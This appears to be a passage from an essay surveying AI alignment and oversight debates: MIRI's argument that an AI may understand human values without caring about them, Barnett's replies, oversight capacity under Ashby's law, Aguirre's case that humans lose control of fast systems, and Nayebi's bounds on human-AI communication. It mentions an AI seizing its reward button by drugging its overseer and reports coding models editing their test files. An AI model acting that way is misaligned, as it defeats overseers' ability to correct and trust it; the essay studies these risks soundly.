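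Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger say they never argued that AI would fail to understand human values. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky explains that the argument concerns the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could predict. Soares has said that the alignment problem lies mostly in directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all, and less in choosing the goal.

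MIRI's technical agenda compares this with contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them object to contraceptives. Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* applies the point to programmers who build a machine before they fully understand human values. The machine may come to understand those values perfectly, but it will keep pursuing the cruder goal the programmers gave it.

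Barnett accepts that getting an AI to care about human values may be hard, and says that GPT-4 doesn't settle the matter. But he takes Bensinger's essay as evidence that MIRI once thought both specifying the values and instilling them would be hard. In the essay, a genie pursues its assigned goal exactly, and disaster follows because the programmers specified the wrong goal. Barnett infers that specifying the values has turned out to be easier.

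In a later exchange, Barnett argued that a usable value function would also simplify the rest of the problem, because developers would only have to make an AI care about the function's output rather than something as complicated as human values. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at such a function, and that the function has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that it can get the same result by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button.

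Barnett answered that overseers can probably keep control of the function, because evaluating is generally easier than producing and they can use tools with no goals of their own. The experiments described earlier give both sides some support. In Barnett's favor, a critic helped a weak judge train a better solver of mathematics problems. On the other side, Redwood's coding models edited their test files, which is a modest version of seizing the button.

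Complexity matters less to this part of the argument than one might expect. As another commenter pointed out, if developers had no influence over an AI's goals and those goals were like random strings of bits, even a simple target would almost never appear. A particular 20-bit string turns up about once in a million tries. Complexity becomes important when developers have partial influence. If they could fix 1,000 bits of a system's goals, they could fully determine a 900-bit target, but a 1,020-bit target would leave 20 bits to chance.

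Training doesn't draw goals at random, and a language model already represents many human concepts. If the model can adopt one of these concepts as a goal, selecting it may take few bits. However, the accuracy of GPT-4's moral judgements doesn't show whether training reliably makes a concept into a goal.

### How much overseers have to supply

Overseers might have to supply the evaluator's content once or keep supplying it indefinitely. Ashby's law of requisite variety suggests a way to think about this. Suppose an honest AI system refers decisions to people whenever it is unsure, and 50 overseers can each make 200 careful judgements a day, or 10,000 in total. If the system makes 10 million decisions a day, it can refer one in 1,000. At 100 million, it can refer only one in 10,000.

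The overseers might fall behind, or technology might speed up their thinking. The number of decisions that need human judgement might also stay roughly constant while the system grows, though this would take some luck. In the most convenient case, people convey what they want in a finite message, and the system applies it to every later decision. That message would be short if the system's concepts resembled human ones, but could approach the size of a complete description of a human brain if they didn't.

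We can't use Ashby's law to determine which case we are in, because applying it requires already knowing which disturbances need separate responses. It seems plausible that a finite message is enough when the standard is fixed and the system already understands it. This is less plausible if people's values change, or if the system creates situations that nobody has formed a view about. For example, someone asked today how to divide an inheritance among copies of a digital person might need to invent a standard, which no earlier message could have contained.

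The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that people could not keep meaningful control of superintelligence even if it were perfectly aligned. He counts people as in control only if they can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th of the company's speed. An eight-hour night is then 400 hours for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If the executive makes 100 decisions in a day of their own time, the company gets two for each of its days. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that even well-meaning employees would find ways around such a slow boss and take more and more authority for themselves.

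The example gives a reason to build more of the target values into the system. An executive who can't review most decisions has to rely on employees who already know what the executive would want. But even if the employees judge well, the executive may get the desired results and still lose the power to change the company's direction. Speed therefore threatens human control even if the evaluator's model includes every human value.

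In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define people as being in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people don't in principle need direct control of an AI system. For example, a town that wants a dependable food supply needn't approve every decision of the software that routes its lorries, but it has to notice shortages and have some way to relieve them, such as spare stocks or another supplier.

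Overseers then need enough variety to deal with threats to the food supply, which may be far less than they would need to direct the software. Chin and colleagues also require that the goals of a system's parts be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal. If the routing software keeps shelves full by diverting food from the next town, the town's overseers could see good readings until their neighbours complained. Part of the value target therefore returns, but as a few broad goals and the conflicts between them.

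More records don't necessarily make the overseers' task easier. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Jeroen Janssen describes one AI agent that reads confidential documents about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Each is allowed to do its job, and they break the rules only if information from the documents reaches the traders. Overseers can't tell from a log of every action whether the agents broke the rules unless the log also records where the information came from and which sources and recipients the rules cover.

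Janssen credits Aguirre with a related way to apply to human overseers the idea that regulators need models. By his account, even for overseers who can act on the system, Conant and Ashby's theorem supports only the need for a model and doesn't specify what it must contain. In the trading example, the model contains a rule about confidential information and facts about where that information went. An overseer could use these to establish a breach without having an opinion on whether the rule is just.

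People must first agree on rules of that kind, which takes communication. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi proves lower bounds on how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about many objectives. The work builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, their estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson later studied how much such people must communicate to reach approximate agreement.

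Nayebi's version treats alignment as approximate agreement, with high probability, among several agents on every one of a list of objectives. The bounds are for the worst case, in which the objectives give the agents no shortcut. A simple count shows why more objectives require more communication. Suppose a person has 1,000 unrelated objectives, each with a value between 0 and 1, and an AI system has to learn every value to within 0.01. Each value requires at least log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so the person has to convey at least 5,600 bits. That is only 700 bytes, but if each comparison conveys at most one bit, the person has to make at least 5,600 comparisons. For 10,000 people with unrelated values, the total is 56 million bits.

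Human values are rarely unrelated in this way. Someone who hates being lied to by a doctor probably also hates being lied to by a bank, and a pretrained model can guess the second from the first. Such guesses can greatly reduce the communication needed, but they risk overriding the unusual person who feels differently about banks. The worst-case bounds are therefore a reason not to ask people to spell out every value from scratch, but they are much less informative about a system that starts with a good guess. They also measure the communication needed to reach agreement, and a system can agree completely with a person who is mistaken.
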